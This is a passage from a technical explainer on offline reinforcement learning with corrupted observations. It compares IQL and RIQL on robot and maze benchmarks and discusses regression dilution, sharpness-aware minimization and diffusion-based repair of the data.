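|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Target | Only through the critic | Only through the weights |
| Next state | Target | Only through the critic | Only through the weights |
| Action | Input | Input to the critic's estimate | Target |
| Observation | Input | Input | Input |

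When only the observation is corrupted, the recorded action, reward and next state are correct, but all three networks learn to associate them with the wrong state. The Huber loss helps little here because the targets are correct.

Averaging over many records tends to cancel random errors in a network's targets, but not in its inputs. Suppose doctors give higher doses to patients with higher blood pressure, and a faulty device adds random errors to the pressure readings. Some patients with very high readings actually have ordinary pressure and received ordinary doses, which lowers the average dose for very high readings. Likewise, some patients with very low readings have ordinary pressure, and their doses raise the average for very low readings. The dose therefore appears to depend less on blood pressure than it really does, and collecting more records of the same kind does not change this.

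Statisticians call this effect regression dilution. It is also what shrank the critic's slope in the example of mislabeled doses. For a straight-line relationship with one input, it multiplies the slope by

variance of the true input / (variance of the true input + variance of the noise).

As in that example, the standard random corruption adds a variance of 0.1 to each normalized measurement and reduces the slope to 91% of its original value, which seems harmless.

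The loss can be much larger when two measurements are closely related. Suppose the state contains a patient's blood pressure from this visit and the last one, and the right dose depends on whether the pressure is rising. Both readings have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. Their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, and the noise in the two readings adds 0.2. The slope on the difference therefore falls to 0.1/0.3, a third of its true size. The slope on their sum keeps 95%, so the program still learns to treat high pressure but largely ignores whether it is rising.

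| Correlation between the readings | Slope kept on their difference, scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 2% |

A robot's balance may well depend on such small differences, such as the angle of one joint relative to another. A weaker response to them would be sensible if the robot's future readings had the same errors, but the trained policies run in a clean simulator, where the differences are real and require the full response.

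### Why larger errors can do less harm

According to this calculation, doubling the corruption scale should be very damaging. Yang and colleagues' scores on the two robots they tested at both scales do not fit that prediction:

| Test | IQL, scale 1 | IQL, scale 2 | RIQL, scale 1 | RIQL, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, random | 27.2 | 27.4 | 28.4 | 50.3 |
| Hopper, random | 52.0 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
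| Walker2d, adversarial | 37.7 | 47.0 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, adversarial | 32.8 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 57.0 |

IQL scores higher at the doubled corruption scale in all four tests, and RIQL does in three. IQL also beats RIQL on Hopper under the larger random noise. Some of these differences could be chance, since the Hopper scores under random noise have standard deviations of up to 17 points, but the table gives no evidence that larger errors do more harm.

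A likely reason is that neural networks can fit more than straight lines. A large error often produces a combination of readings that no real patient has, and a flexible network can learn a separate response to such combinations without changing its response to real ones. In the blood pressure example, suppose the readings follow a normal distribution, and consider records whose two readings differ by a typical amount (0.32, one standard deviation). About 19% of those records are false at scale 1, but only about 11% are at scale 2, because the larger noise moves more of the false records outside the normal range. The robots' states contain many more than two measurements, which should make false states even easier to separate from real ones.

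Regression dilution is therefore only part of the explanation. It arises when a network smooths over nearby states, which it must do to some extent because almost no state occurs twice.

### False credit from a false state

IQL's imitation weights create a further problem. If the critic fits a record whose state has changed from s to ŝ, the record's apparent advantage is

Q(s,a) − V(ŝ) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] + [V(s) − V(ŝ)].

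The first bracket is the action's true advantage. The second is the difference in value between the true state and the recorded one, and it does not depend on the action.

Suppose stable patients have a value of 10 and critically ill patients a value of 4. A stable patient receives a small maintenance dose, but the archive lists readings typical of critical illness. The record therefore appears to show a critically ill patient who did extremely well on a small dose. Its advantage is about 6, so with β = 3 its uncapped weight is exp(18), or about 66 million. The opposite error, which makes a critically ill patient look stable, gives an advantage of about −6 and a weight close to zero. As a result, IQL learns to give critically ill patients the dose that suits stable ones. The equivalent mistake for a robot would be to keep its normal stride when it is about to fall.

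The adversarial test makes states look worse, so it should produce many of these falsely impressive records. Yet IQL's average score is about the same as under random noise (34.4 against 33.5), and RIQL's is 13 points higher than under random noise. Perhaps the adversarial test puts false records mostly among states that look dangerous, which a robot that runs well seldom enters, while random noise also puts them among states the robot visits often. Yang and colleagues did not investigate this difference.

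The Ant Maze results fit the false-credit explanation better than they fit regression dilution. The corruption there was as mild as for next states, with a rate of 20% and a scale of 0.3. The added variance is 0.006, which would shrink a slope on a single measurement by 0.6%, but IQL lost nearly all of its score. The clean-data scores below again come from separate runs listed in *Drift Q-Learning*.

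| Ant Maze task | IQL, clean data | IQL, false observations | RIQL, false observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 66 | 7.4 | 18.0 |
| Medium, diverse | 74 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Large, play | 42 | 0.0 | 27.3 |
| Large, diverse | 30 | 0.0 | 24.9 |

In a maze with γ = 0.99, being one step closer to the goal raises the value by about 1%, while an error of ten steps in the recorded position changes it by about 10%. The error can therefore easily outweigh the action's true advantage. RIQL does better, but it scores higher in the large mazes than in the medium ones, whereas IQL on clean data does the opposite. This difference has no obvious explanation.

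On the medium-expert datasets, the value estimates again do more harm than good in some tests:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 51.6 | 106.2 | 52.7 |
| IQL | 71.0 | 71.1 | 23.2 |
| RIQL | 79.7 | 101.3 | 76.2 |

BC beats IQL by about 35 points on Walker2d and 30 on Hopper. When most of the recorded behavior is good, copying all of it equally is safer than using weights that depend on corrupted states. RIQL recovers most of the lost score, although its Hopper score has a standard deviation of 24.2.

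### The 2025 re-run

Xu and Chen repeated the comparison between IQL and RIQL in November 2025, keeping the original settings but using three seeds. They tested corrupted observations alone and a mixture of corrupted observations, actions and rewards. The mixture did not include corrupted next states, the case where RIQL's advantage had been largest.

| Test (average of three robots) | IQL | RIQL | IQL with SAM | RIQL with SAM |
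|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations, random | 34.7 | 33.5 | 46.1 | 39.3 |
| Mixture, random | 34.2 | 34.4 | 42.7 | 39.7 |
| **Both random tests** | **34.5** | **34.0** | **44.4** | **39.5** |
| Observations, adversarial | 31.1 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 50.4 |
| Mixture, adversarial | 13.8 | 33.2 | 28.2 | 29.7 |
| **Both adversarial tests** | **22.5** | **38.2** | **36.0** | **40.1** |

RIQL kept its advantage under adversarial corruption but lost it under random corruption. With random observation noise, RIQL still led by 5 or 6 points on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but on Hopper it scored 44.1 against IQL's 58.4. In the original experiments, RIQL had led on Hopper, 62.4 to 52.0. Three or four seeds are too few to show which ranking is right, but the original 6-point average lead under random observation noise is clearly fragile.

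### Sharpness-aware minimization

The last two columns show the effect of Xu and Chen's own proposal, which changes how a network trains but not its loss function. It uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 to find network weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. For example, one set of weights might have a loss of 1 that a small change raises to 11, while another has a loss of 2 that the same change raises only to 3. SAM would select the second set, whereas ordinary training would select the first because its loss is lower before the change.

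Formally, SAM minimizes the largest value of L(θ + ε) over all changes ε of length ρ or less, where θ stands for the network's weights. It approximates this in two steps:

1. It moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so ε = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖.
2. It computes the gradient at that worse point and uses it to update the original weights.

Xu and Chen suggest that corrupted data creates sharp minima, where the loss is low but small disturbances cause large errors in the value estimates. The connection with false observations is plausible because a network's first layer multiplies each measurement by weights, so a measurement that is 5% too high has the same effect as its weights being 5% too large. A network that tolerates small changes in its weights should therefore tolerate some errors in its inputs.

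They tried SAM on each of RIQL's networks, using HalfCheetah with random observation noise. Without SAM, RIQL scored 26.0.

| SAM applied to | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 24.3 | 24.3 | 22.5 |
| Critics | 19.9 | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| State value V | 26.3 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

When each network was smoothed on its own, only V benefited. Xu and Chen do not explain why, but the networks' roles suggest a possible reason. V supplies part of the critics' targets and the baseline for every imitation weight, so a smoother V improves both. The critics must distinguish between actions with nearly equal values, and smoothing could erase those differences. The test used only one robot, so it can't confirm this explanation.

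In the main experiments, Xu and Chen therefore applied SAM only to V. IQL improved in all twelve combinations of robot and corruption, and its average score rose by about 10 points under random corruption and 14 under adversarial corruption. Nearly half of the adversarial gain comes from one test, the Hopper mixture, where the score rose from 16.3 to 55.3 with a standard deviation of 27.9.

RIQL got worse in four of its twelve tests, although Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent for both algorithms. On the Hopper mixture under adversarial changes, RIQL's score fell from 60.4 to 49.8. Under random corruption, IQL with SAM beats RIQL with SAM, so RIQL's extra critics and Huber loss don't help there.

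SAM has the same tuning problem as RIQL. In the main experiments, its radius ρ ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the robot, the algorithm and whether the corruption is random or adversarial. Xu and Chen report that performance peaked at ρ = 0.15 in their comparison of networks, but their main result for the same robot and corruption reached a higher score, 33.7, with ρ = 1.0.

### Repairing the data before training

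Another approach is to correct the corrupted states before any policy trains on them. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise that was deliberately added to its training examples. Subtracting the predicted noise from a sample, usually over many steps, recovers a clean one.

A corrupted archive poses a problem for this method, because an ordinary diffusion model treats the false records as examples of clean data and learns to reproduce them. ADG (ambient diffusion-guided dataset recovery) works around this in three stages:

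1. A first model, the detector, trains only on heavily noised samples. ADG then asks it to predict the noise in each original record and marks the record as false if the prediction is large.
2. A second model, the denoiser, trains in the ordinary way on the records that the detector accepted.
3. The denoiser corrects the marked records, and the offline algorithm trains on the repaired dataset.

The heavy noise in the first stage hides the difference between true and false records. Suppose false measurements contain normally distributed errors with a variance of 1/3. If the noise ADG adds makes up 1% of a sample's variance, the KL divergence between true and false samples is about 1.28 per measurement. If it makes up half, the divergence is about 0.02. The detector can then learn the common structure of the data without learning the individual errors. Too much noise would hide that structure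 as well, so ADG has to add enough to hide the errors but not the structure. Liu and colleagues prove that enough noise can make the divergence as small as one likes, but they assume that a small divergence is enough for good training.

Both models process each record together with the five before it and the five after it. When Liu and colleagues gave the models only one state at a time, detection, repair and IQL's score all became much worse. A blood pressure of 150 is not suspicious by itself, but it is if the readings just before and after it are 110.

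Liu and colleagues, who presented ADG at NeurIPS 2025, store data as sequences, so each altered state corrupts two transitions. The table gives averages over the three robots with random noise in 30% of the states. The last two columns use a tenth of the data.

| Method | All data: corrupted | All data: repaired | 10% of data: corrupted | 10% of data: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 28.1 | 43.0 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
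| RIQL | 22.7 | 44.5 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 42.1 | 58.0 | 20.1 | 32.6 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 46.9 | 55.3 | 23.1 | 28.4 |

On the full datasets, repairing the data raises IQL's average score by 15 points and RIQL's by 22, but both still score lower than Robust Decision Transformer does on corrupted data. Liu and colleagues describe performance after repair as close to that on clean data, which seems generous for IQL. After repair, IQL scores 28.8 on HalfCheetah, 27.9 on Walker2d and 72.2 on Hopper, while *Drift Q-Learning* lists 45, 73 and 95 for clean data.

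RIQL again has no general advantage over IQL before repair. Across twelve tasks, including ones with a robot arm in a kitchen and a robotic hand, IQL averages 24.9 and RIQL 24.7 under random state noise. Under adversarial changes to the states, IQL averages 32.2 and RIQL 31.1. Yang and colleagues tuned RIQL for independently corrupted transitions, so its settings may not have suited this test.

These results also bear on the earlier question of whether shared errors are easier for IQL's critic to handle. On Hopper, IQL scored 1.3 in Yang and colleagues' test, where only next states were corrupted, and 47.6 in Liu and colleagues' test, where V also trains on the corrupted states. The experiments were separate, but the large gap supports the idea that states V was not trained on cause much of the collapse on Hopper. On Walker2d, IQL scored about the same in both tests, with 17.7 in the first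 and 17.5 in the second.

### Why deleting false records is not enough

Liu and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, deleting the records that a detector flags as false, with IQL, RIQL and other methods. Deletion did not fully restore performance, especially when data was scarce, and deleting more aggressively did not help. They also made a "purified" dataset by using the true labels to remove every false record the detector had missed. Repaired data gave better results than even this dataset, though elsewhere they say only that the two were comparable for IQL and RIQL.

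Deleting every transition that contains a false state removes more data than the corruption rate suggests. When 30% of the states in a sequence are false, 51% of the transitions contain at least one of them, as calculated earlier, so deletion leaves only 49%. The smallest HalfCheetah dataset would shrink from 20,000 transitions to about 9,800.

It also interrupts the spread of value estimates from later states to earlier ones. A surviving transition leads to a true next state s', but V trains on s' only if the transition that starts there has also survived. That transition is missing whenever the state after s' was false, which happens 30% of the time. The critic's target then depends on V's estimate for a state that V never trains on. This should do less harm than a false state would, because s' is real, but the original data did not have this gap. Methods that learn from whole sequences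 are harmed more because they need unbroken ones.

Repair takes relatively little time. On Walker2d, the three stages of ADG took 0.78 hours in total, compared with 3.9 hours to train IQL. But repair can also lower performance. With normally distributed noise and a tenth of the Walker2d data, IQL's score fell from 15.3 to 6.7 after repair.

ADG also relies on false states differing noticeably from neighboring states. A blood pressure monitor that slowly drifts upward would produce a smooth series of wrong readings, which the detector could easily fail to flag. Liu and colleagues warn that the method may miss long-range connections in tasks with sparse rewards or abrupt changes. They did not test it on Ant Maze, where false observations do IQL the most damage.

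### Work from 2026

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) gives the first guarantee for Q-learning when an adversary can alter both the observed next state and the reward at a small share of steps. Its algorithm updates its values using a robust estimate computed from a whole batch of experience, so no single false record can change them directly. The guarantee covers online learning with a table of values, so it does not apply to IQL, which learns offline with neural networks.

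Chen and colleagues study errors that arise after training. Their October 2026 benchmark includes a version of IQL trained against an adversary that alters its observations, which is meant to make the policy reliable when a sensor fails during use. Across 273 test conditions, they found that the kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would perform best.
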